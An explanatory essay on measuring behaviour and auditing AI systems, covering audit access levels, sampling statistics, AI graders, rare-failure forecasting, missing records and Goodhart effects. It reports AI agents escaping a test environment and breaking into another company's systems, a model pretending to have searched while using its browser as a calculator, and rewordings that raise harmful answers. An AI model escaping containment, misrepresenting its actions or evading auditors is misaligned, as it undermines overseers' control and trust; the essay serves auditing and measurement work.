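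This study has serious gaps for anyone interested in risk. The system drops any group of actions that involves too few customers, so dangerous behaviour by a handful of them would not appear. The company also could not tell real actions from tests, and it suspects that many of the riskiest actions, such as attempts to steal data, were safety evaluations. It could not see whether a customer's staff later reviewed the agent's work. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, but a larger sample of the same kind does not fill these gaps.

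A staged test can provide information that a summary leaves out, because the testers know exactly what they planted. At the bank, they could submit forged requests for dummy accounts through the normal customer channel and count how many the approvers stop. The result depends on the forgeries, and a bank that plants only crude ones will get a misleadingly high score. In *Counting the Bandages*, reviews caught 89% of planted errors in which a figure belonged to another company, because these errors left a duplicate in the draft, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds.

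Logs and tests don't show why people behave as they do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that someone who keeps approving an agent's requests may be acting from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. The bank could interview its approvers, or spend a morning watching them work, to learn which of these explains its unopened requests.

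Incident records can also point to causes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents that mishandled people's files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the agent's request did not make clear what it would do to the files. These figures are useful to people who design approval screens, but without a count of all the times agents handled files, they do not show how often agents damage them.

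### What outside auditors need to see

The bank's analyst works inside the organisation and can ask for any log, but an outside auditor sees only what the company agrees to provide. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sorts the relevant information into structural, procedural, operational and technical kinds, and warns that an auditor with restricted access may be able to confirm what a policy is meant to do but not whether it works.

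*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced AI developers. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the previous level.

| Level | Length | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, through its ordinary interface; a few internal documents; some key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
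| 2 | Months | Samples of logs; decision records; past incidents; staff in several departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Years | The inner workings of all models; any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
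| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At the first level, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. From the second level up, they gather enough direct evidence to say whether the company did what its policy required. They might repeat some of the company's safety tests, compare the release checklist with the records of a launch, and ask staff how the launch decision was really made. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level and $1 million or more at the second. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

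Goyal and colleagues tested how much an auditor loses by seeing only a model's answers. In one experiment, a dishonest developer receives an auditor's question about one case and returns the model's answer to a similar case with the opposite result. A lender could do this to make a biased model look fair. The researchers trained 1,500 small models and checked whether an auditor's software could detect the substituted answers. With only yes-or-no answers, the software did no better than guessing, regardless of its computing power or the number of questions it asked, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show which case produced it. Detection improved with access to the model's raw score, and improved further with access to its internal calculations.

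For some other properties, the model's answers are nearly sufficient. The researchers also had auditors estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, using 1,650 small models. Asking more questions made the estimates clearly more accurate, while access to the models' inner workings rarely helped. The measure is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so the auditor mainly needs many answers. However, even a little inside access helped a lot in detecting lies by large language models. A classifier trained on 100 transcripts with one layer of the model's internal activity scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 of a classifier trained on 3,000 transcripts without it.

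The first two experiments used tiny models and artificial data, and a more skilled auditor might do better with the same access. Goyal and colleagues also did not vary access to logs or internal documents. An auditor checking whether a company followed its own launch procedure needs those more than access to the model's inner workings, because questioning the model will not reveal whether a manager skipped a review.

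Auditors have so far had much less access than the higher levels require. According to Goyal and colleagues, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had seven questions agreed beforehand, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report.

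In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that a letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton responded with a list of conditions. The right to publish was soon disputed too. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could make public, to protect trade secrets. Some details of a model's design are legitimately secret, but a count of launches that went ahead without the required review would seldom reveal them.

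## How much behaviour must be sampled, and what does the sample miss?

Software can compare the timestamps of all 200,000 changes that the hypothetical bank handles in a month, so the analyst needs no sample to find the unopened requests. But to find out how often the bank's AI agent changes a payout detail that the customer did not ask it to change, somebody has to read the customer's messages and compare them with what the agent did. Checking all 200,000 changes at ten minutes each would take more than 33,000 hours, so the analyst checks a random sample of 3,000, which takes 500 hours, and finds no violations.

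### What a clean sample rules out

If the true violation rate is p and the observations are independent, each one has a chance of 1 − p of being clean, so:

chance that all n observations are clean = (1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a sample this clean would turn up only 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which leaves:

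upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bank's clean sample of 3,000 gives an upper bound of 0.1%, or 200 violations a month. The agent may have made none, but a sample of this size can't rule out 200. The analyst needs about 30,000 clean observations, and 5,000 hours of reading, to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, which would still allow 20 violations a month. A single violation in the sample raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n.

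The bound on the rate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of changes. A bank ten times as large could also read 3,000 changes, find none wrong and report a rate below 0.1%, but at that bank 0.1% would be 2,000 wrong changes a month. The calculation also assumes that the changes the analyst read were chosen at random. If the head of operations picks 3,000 typical ones, the formula does not apply.

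### Fifty changes from the same session

The observations also have to be independent, and an AI agent's actions often aren't. If the agent misreads an instruction at the start of a session, it may repeat the mistake until the session ends. So 50 clean changes from one session are weaker evidence than one from each of 50 sessions.

Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by a number called the design effect:

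design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of changes observed in each session, and ρ (rho) measures how alike their outcomes are. Rho is 0 if two changes from the same session are no more alike than two from different sessions, and 1 if all changes in a session have the same outcome.

Suppose the analyst's 3,000 changes came from 60 sessions of 50, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the sample carries about as much information as 278 independent observations. The upper bound on the violation rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, or roughly 2,200 violations a month.

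Taking five changes from each of 600 sessions would cut the design effect to 1.8, and taking one from each of 3,000 sessions would remove it. This may take more time per change, because the reader has to learn the context of each new session. The analyst also can't estimate ρ from a sample with no failures, since every observation in it is the same, so ρ has to come from earlier data that includes failures or from a cautious guess.

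### When most of the alarms are false

A language model could label all 200,000 transcripts instead, which would remove the sampling problem but add labelling errors. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the model flags, and specificity is the share of transcripts without violations that it leaves unflagged. Suppose the model has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and the true violation rate is 0.1%.

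| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No violation | 1,998 | 197,802 | 199,800 |
| Total | 2,178 | 197,822 | 200,000 |

Only 180 of the 2,178 flagged cases, about 8%, are real. The general formula, which also appears in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, is:

share of flagged cases that are real = sensitivity × true rate ÷ share flagged

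A manager who took the labels at face value would report a violation rate of 1.09%, about eleven times the true one. Medical researchers have long had the same problem with screening tests, and in 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for it. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by writing the share flagged as the sum of correct and false alarms, then solving for the true rate:

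true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the bank's numbers, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ 0.89 = 0.001, which is the true rate of 0.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to language models that grade other models, and estimates the two error rates from human-labelled cases.

When violations are rare, a small change in the assumed specificity can greatly change the corrected rate. Assuming a specificity of 99.5% instead of 99% would give a corrected rate of 0.66%. Assuming 98.9% would give a rate slightly below zero, which is impossible. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that the correction often produces negative rates and that its usual form treats estimated error rates as known.

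In an example from the article by Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) who took a rapid HIV test in East Africa tested positive. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data could not rule out a rate of zero. Most of that uncertainty came from the specificity, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 people without HIV. At the bank, the analyst would need about 40,000 human-labelled innocent transcripts to reduce the standard error of the specificity to 0.05 percentage points, which is still half the rate being estimated.

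The formula also fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because it then divides by zero. A labeller with those values is as likely to flag an innocent case as a violation, so its labels contain no information about the violation rate.

A labeller's error rates measured on one model may not hold for another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), an AI judge graded two models' answers to biology questions. Its sensitivity and specificity summed to 1.38 for one model's answers and only 1.09 for the other's. When Fiedler used one model's error rates to correct the results for both, the corrected comparison ranked the better model as worse, with apparent confidence. The bank would run the same risk if it measured its labeller's errors on this year's agent and used them to judge whether next year's agent was safer.

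When violations are rare, it is usually better to have people read everything the labeller flags. At ten minutes each, the 2,178 flagged cases would take 363 hours, less than the original sample, and would yield 180 confirmed violations. Dividing by the labeller's 90% sensitivity gives an estimate of 200 violations in total. The analyst still has to know the sensitivity, which is hard to measure from the unflagged cases because only about one in 10,000 of them is a violation. It is more practical to plant known violations and count how many the labeller flags, provided they resemble the real ones.

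### Looking where violations are likely

The analyst can also sample more heavily from the changes most likely to go wrong. Suppose 10,000 of the month's changes involve customers with several accounts, where the agent could easily alter the wrong account. The analyst reads 2,000 of these, or one in five, and 1,000 of the other 190,000, or one in 190.

If there are 30 violations in the first group and none in the second, the raw rate is 30 out of 3,000, or 1%. This is far too high, because the analyst deliberately looked in the worst place. To correct for this, each violation counts for as many changes as it represents:

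estimated violations = sum, over the violations found, of 1 ÷ chance of selection

Each of the 30 violations counts as five, which gives an estimated total of 150, or 0.075% of all changes. An ordinary random sample of 3,000 changes would probably have found two or three violations, too few for a useful estimate.

Targeting works only as well as the analyst can predict where violations occur. If the sample of 1,000 from the other 190,000 changes had contained one violation, it would have counted as 190 and more than doubled the estimate. The sample contained none, but that is still consistent with a violation rate of 0.3% among those 190,000 changes, or 570 violations.

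Researchers use a similar technique, importance sampling, on language models. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so it may refuse a harmful request thousands of times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely answer to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when they drew 10,000 answers to each.

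Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues therefore altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, drew answers from the altered version, and gave each harmful answer a weight:

weight = chance that the original model writes the answer ÷ chance that the altered model writes it

If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write an answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of an answer. The method matched the results of brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It needs access to the model's weights and depends on an AI judge to detect harm.

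Even an accurate estimate of how often a model answers one request harmfully is a poor guide to similar requests. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was less than one in a million, but it rose to 19% for one of the rewordings.

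### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Targeted sampling deliberately causes the failures it measures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, warn that causing severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. The alternative is to measure how close a model comes to failing and extrapolate.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this with a test set of 100 to 1,000 requests. They estimate the probability that each request would produce the harmful behaviour, even if it never does so in the test. If the highest probability in 100 requests is one in a million and the highest in 1,000 is one in 10,000, a request in a much larger set may well succeed. The researchers convert each probability p into a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values. Among the highest scores, the share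 of requests above a given score falls in a predictable way:

ln(share of requests scoring above s) ≈ a × s + b

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it. To forecast the worst of 90,000 requests, they find the score at which the share is 1 in 90,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 requests were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but just counting failures would have given an estimate of zero.

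The forecast assumes that future requests will be the same kinds as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they aren't, but say that users may try new things and adversaries may adapt. Schwarzer and Niekum found that the method can fail badly on real conversations. They took prompts labelled toxic in a public collection of chats and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

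A rare kind of prompt can be missing from a small test set but present in a large deployment. If a model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on the rare kind, no forecast based only on common prompts can predict it. One proposed solution is to train the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In the proposal's two main experiments, this cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 and about 60, but both used artificial tasks (a password game and a simple grid world).

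OpenAI has tried to make the test set resemble real use as closely as possible. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies and later compared the counts with what the released model did.

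The simulation was good at predicting which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Across three releases, the rate of some type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while a test made of prompts that earlier models had handled badly did so in seven. For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

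Williams and colleagues made their largest prediction error on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software, which a larger sample would not have fixed.

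For the study's sample of about 700,000 conversations, the rule of three gives a bound of roughly 0.0004%. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour about seven times higher, at 0.003%, mainly because they assumed their audit would be sure to notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. The chance of it appearing is about 10%.

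### What lies outside the sampling frame

All these calculations concern events that the analyst could have drawn. For the rest, a larger sample is no help:

overall rate = share covered × rate inside the frame + share not covered × rate outside it

If the bank's log covers 99% of changes and contains no violations, the overall violation rate could still be as high as 1%, ten times the uncertainty left by the clean sample of 3,000. The 400 changes that appeared in the payment system but not in the approval log are 0.2% of the total, which is twice the 200 violations that the sample could not rule out. The analyst would learn more by tracing those 400 than by reading another 400 from the log.

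Some AI use never reaches the bank's logs. An approver short of time might paste a customer's letter into a personal chatbot and ask whether it looks genuine. The bank has not registered that chatbot, so the error rate for registered systems doesn't include the chatbot's mistakes. In EY's survey, 26% of decision-makers said their company couldn't detect unauthorised agents. People can also deliberately keep events out of the sample, as METR's developers did with the tasks they wanted AI for.

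Large samples have gaps of this kind too. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations, but excluded traffic from business customers, OpenAI staff, its coding product, and software that connects directly to the models. They also excluded conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Many of the more consequential uses of AI probably fall into one of these groups. The researchers say their estimates best represent the remaining traffic, though they simulated OpenAI employees' coding work in a separate experiment.

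A sample can also go out of date. At 3,000 changes a month, the bank's analyst needs ten months to collect 30,000 clean observations. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, the analyst can collect at most 9,000 for each version, and the bound for each will stay above 0.03%, or about 67 violations a month. Pooling the versions would give a larger sample, but the analyst would have to assume that they behave alike.

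Behaviour can change without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI had updated the models' standing instructions during those periods, which may explain some of the variation. New tools, world events and the time of year can also change what people ask for. If the bank starts to accept requests by voice in December, a sample from November will contain no voice requests, however large it is.

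### Records that stop when things get worse

Missing records are most misleading when the behaviour being measured is the reason they are missing. Air pollution monitoring in the United States is a well-documented example. Federal law limits pollution, but state and local governments run the monitors that check whether they comply. Each monitor is usually allowed to miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings in a quarter. Federal regulators ignore the missing days, and so in effect assume that the air was as clean on those days as on the others.

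In September 2013, lane closures at the George Washington Bridge caused five days of traffic jams in New Jersey. The closures were an act of political revenge, though officials called them a traffic study at the time. A nearby pollution monitor on the roof of a Jersey City firehouse recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in a decade. The federal Environmental Protection Agency blamed an equipment malfunction.

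Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for a pattern in gaps in air-quality data. They used local governments' public alerts about expected bad air to identify when officials had reason to expect high readings. The Jersey City monitor produced a reading on an average of 88% of scheduled days, but over 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014, that share fell by 28 percentage points on the day of the alert.

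They then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors across the country. Some would show a drop by chance, so the researchers compared each result with results for randomly chosen alert dates and controlled for the number of tests. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Monitors in counties already breaking federal limits were 64% more likely to be suspicious than monitors elsewhere in the same state, which fits the idea that officials were trying to avoid penalties.

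Mu and colleagues also estimated the missing readings from nearby monitors and from models that use satellite data. At the suspicious monitors, very polluted days were more common among the missing days than among the recorded ones. At the other monitors, missing and recorded days looked the same.

EPA officials suggested to the researchers that local agencies may have been taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. Mu and colleagues reply that such maintenance, if it happened, made the monitors miss the peaks. The statistics don't reveal anybody's motive, but the effect on the record is similar either way, because the average of the remaining days makes the air look cleaner than it was. (Polluters who behave better on days when they know a monitor is running create a different problem, since the readings are then accurate for those days.)

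A bank's log could fail in the same way without any intent to deceive. Suppose the logging software drops entries when the system is overloaded, which is also when approvers are most rushed. The log might be 98% complete over the month but still miss most of the violations, because they are among the 4,000 missing changes. The analyst can use Mu and colleagues' method to check whether gaps in the log coincide with days when the bank had reason to expect trouble, such as the end of the month or the days after a data theft.

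### How many miles show that a driverless car is safe?

Driverless cars are the largest public test of these ideas, because companies count the miles and the authorities record the crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that these cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that of American drivers in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. The calculation uses the same reasoning as the rule of three.

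Showing that the cars are better takes much longer. The table gives the miles needed for three kinds of event, at 95% confidence. The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| What the driving has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
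| The cars' own rate to within 20%, if it is about the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone. They wrote that developers would also need simulations, staged scenarios and pilot schemes, along with rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in.

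Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has enough miles to answer part of the question. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). That is well beyond the 161 million miles in the table, and an 82% difference is much easier to detect than a 20% one, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The result still depends on how Waymo chose the human drivers for comparison.

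The same miles provide much less evidence about deaths, because at the national rate human drivers would have had about three over that distance, too few for a reliable comparison. The cars also share much of their software, so if one mishandles an unusual situation, the others may well do the same. This makes the 270 million miles less independent than miles driven by thousands of different people.

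This became a practical problem in November 2026. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones on freeways, and that a video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" (also quoted in Kelety (2026), *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways everywhere. It had already halted freeway rides in California once that year over safety problems.

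Waymo says the incidents caused no injuries or collisions. If so, they don't change its injury record, and both findings can be right. An injury rate per mile averages over all of a company's driving, most of which involves no closed freeway lanes. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had used freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas.

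For this fault, the exposure is the number of closures the cars encountered. Suppose, for illustration, that Waymo's cars had driven 10 million miles on freeways and met a closure once every 50,000 miles, or 200 closures in all. Even if they had handled every one correctly, the rule of three would have put the upper bound on their failure rate at 1.5% per closure, despite the 270 million miles they had driven in total.

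Later researchers have criticised the mileage calculation for ignoring everything known about a car except the distance it has driven. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, describes work on how much safe driving adds to the confidence engineers already had, including after a change to the car or its use. The post's conclusion is only slightly more hopeful, because strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on that earlier confidence.

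California's regulator acted without a precise failure rate because a few incidents of the same kind were enough to suggest a fault that would recur with more driving. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems. With its cars off the freeways, Waymo will have to gather much of the evidence for a correction from staged closures and simulations. About 300 independent closures without a failure would support a claim that the cars fail at fewer than 1% of closures like the ones tested.

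## What happens when a behavioural measure becomes a target?

Even a complete and accurate log can become less informative once people's pay depends on it. Suppose that, after the analyst's report, the hypothetical bank sets its approvers a target of opening and approving every request on the day it arrives, with a bonus for meeting it. A month later, the log shows that approvers opened 100% of the 200,000 requests, up from 69%, but approved 62,000 of them two seconds after opening them. Those 62,000 approvals took about 34 hours of staff time in total, whereas proper reviews, at two minutes each, would have taken about 2,070 hours.

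The British economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in a 1975 article on monetary policy, writing that a pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 paper on the theory of AI agents). At the bank, the pattern was that approvers who opened a request usually read it, and the pressure was the bonus. The more familiar wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, came later.

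In 1976, the American psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim than Goodhart's, which covers only the loss of information. Campbell argued that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. Campbell's example was school tests, which may be good indicators of achievement under normal teaching. When scores become the goal, they lose their value as indicators and also make the teaching worse.

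### Four mechanisms

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) divided Goodhart effects into four kinds: regressional (selection on noise), extremal (extreme values), causal (mistaken causes) and adversarial (deliberate gaming). *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them.

Selection on noise needs no dishonesty. Suppose that before it set the target, the bank had looked for its best approver to train the others, and picked someone who had opened 89% of requests in a month when the average was 69%. Some of that 20-point lead came from lasting habits and some from luck, such as a quiet month:

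score = true value + error

If true values and errors are independent and both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of the true lead is:

expected true lead = observed lead × variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

When true values and errors vary equally, the fraction is one half, so people picked for high scores are on average only half as far above the rest as they look. The bank should therefore expect this approver to open about 79% of requests next month. *Embedded Agency* suggests that this is the easiest mechanism to deal with, because anyone who knows roughly how noisy a score is can correct for it.

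A relationship that holds in the usual range may not hold at extreme values. Among approvers who open between 50% and 90% of requests, those who open more probably check more. But the approvers have about 30 seconds per change, so none of them can reach 100% by reading properly. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) distinguishes two ways such a relationship can fail. A factor that people left out of their reasoning may come to dominate, as reading time does here. Or the push for a higher score may change the conditions, as it would if thieves learned that approvals took two seconds and sent more forgeries.

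Managers mistake the cause when they try to improve an outcome by changing something that is only correlated with it. Approvers who open more requests may catch more fraud only because conscientious people do both. If so, ordering everyone to open requests will not make them conscientious. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, but selecting answers for length may produce longer ones that are no better.

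Deliberate gaming is the mechanism most people think of. For example, an approver who knows how the bank calculates the bonus might open and close each request just to earn the bonus, or write a script to do this.

The damage a target does depends partly on how wrong the measure can be in the worst cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the form depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. If open rates at the bank are never more than a few points off, the approvers with the highest rates will still mostly be good ones. But if a script can produce 10,000 false openings in a night, most of the top-ranked approvers will be people who use scripts.

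### Injury rates at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. Contract workers had just come back from a lunch celebrating the site's excellent injury record, according to Insurance Journal (2012).

That record had affected people's pay. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) found that in 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus plan was the recordable injury rate, the yearly number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers. The rate made up 10% of the bonus, while cost measures made up 50%. The rate excludes deaths, so it left out the three people who died at the site in 2004, and bonuses rose that year. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told BP's head of refining that the injury rate was the "best ever".

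Measures of the equipment's condition were getting worse over the same period. Leaks and other escapes of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The refinery tracked this number, but nobody's bonus depended on it. According to a BP safety executive, senior managers considered intervening further at Texas City but did not, because injury rates had improved.

The main problem was that the injuries counted in the injury rate and the explosion had different causes. Many of those injuries come from falls and vehicle accidents, whereas the explosion happened because operators overfilled a tower while faulty instruments gave them false readings. Safer use of ladders could therefore lower the injury rate without making such an explosion less likely. Staff at the refinery also recorded 48,000 observations of people at work in 2004, but the observation programme seldom looked at equipment or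 at what management did.

Gaming may also have played a part. According to the refinery's own safety plan for 2005, the site was not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences", so some of the improvement in the injury rate may not have been real. The Board did not blame the explosion on a bonus formula alone, since years of budget cuts had left the plant in disrepair. The low injury rate helped to hide how serious the disrepair was.

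Something similar happened to BP five years later on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Insurance Journal reports that company officials had flown there partly to commend the crew for having no injuries that kept anyone off work, and that the rig exploded the same day.

### How often drivers took over from self-driving cars

Companies that tested self-driving cars in California used to report each year how many miles the cars drove and how often they "disengaged". The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology failed or safety required the test driver to take over.

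The press used the reports to compare companies. The Robot Report, for example, called General Motors' Cruise a distant second to Waymo, and calculated that Cruise's cars averaged one disengagement every 1,214 miles (105 in 127,516 miles). A company could improve this figure by writing better software, but also by testing on emptier roads or deciding afterwards that safety had not required a takeover. Most dangerously, it could encourage test drivers to wait longer before they took the wheel.

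Outsiders could not count unreported takeovers, so it is uncertain how far companies did any of this. techyes' *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018* reports that the vague definition let companies avoid reporting certain events. According to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, commenters on the new rules feared that the requirement would lead to over-reporting of routine takeovers that had nothing to do with safety. If both concerns are right, different companies' figures were hardly comparable.

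California dropped the reports in April 2026. Companies must now report system failures, cases where a driverless car stops in traffic and somebody has to retrieve it, and, during testing, hard braking. Braking counts as hard if, on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, the car slows by 3 metres per second or more, at a rate above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. This fixed definition leaves much less to the company's judgement, but a company could still tune its cars to brake just below the threshold, even where harder braking would be safer.

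The new rules also close a larger gap. The old reports covered only cars being tested, not those in commercial service. Waymo, the only company with a permit for such a service, drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. State regulators had been learning about stranded driverless cars from social media and the news.

### Publishing the best of 27 scores

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that scores AI models by visitors' votes. Each visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the organisers let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

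Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, without telling the organisers, to see how much luck alone could affect a score. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four models from other developers ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

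Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 20 points, or a standard deviation of about 10. The best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average, because the highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution averages about two standard deviations above the mean. Meta's versions were presumably not identical, so its choice would also have reflected real differences between them, but the published score of a winner chosen this way is still biased upwards. Employers in New York would have created a similar bias if they posted audits mainly when the impact ratios were above 0.8.

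Models can also specialise in what a leaderboard rewards. Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture that included 70% Arena data, and its win rate on a closely related test was 49.9%, compared with 23.5% for a version trained without Arena data. Gains on other tasks were limited. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. This is a reason to check their account of who received favourable treatment, but it hardly affects the result for the identical copies.

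### Ranking employees by their AI use

In 2026 staff at several technology companies responded quickly to being ranked. An employee at Meta built a dashboard that ranked colleagues by how many tokens they used, tokens being the short pieces of text that an AI model reads or writes. Fortune (2026) reports that staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that the top user averaged 281 billion. At $5 per million tokens, the price Fortune used for comparison, the top user's tokens would have cost about $1.4 million. Some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. The dashboard's creator later took it down, and Meta says it did not ask for this.

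Amazon had a ranking too, but closed it. The company said the ranking had achieved its goal of getting people to use AI, but employees told 404 Media they suspected it was too easy to cheat and encouraged expensive waste. Some admitted cheating, one after managers said they were not using AI enough. A senior vice-president reportedly asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI" (Fortune, 2026).

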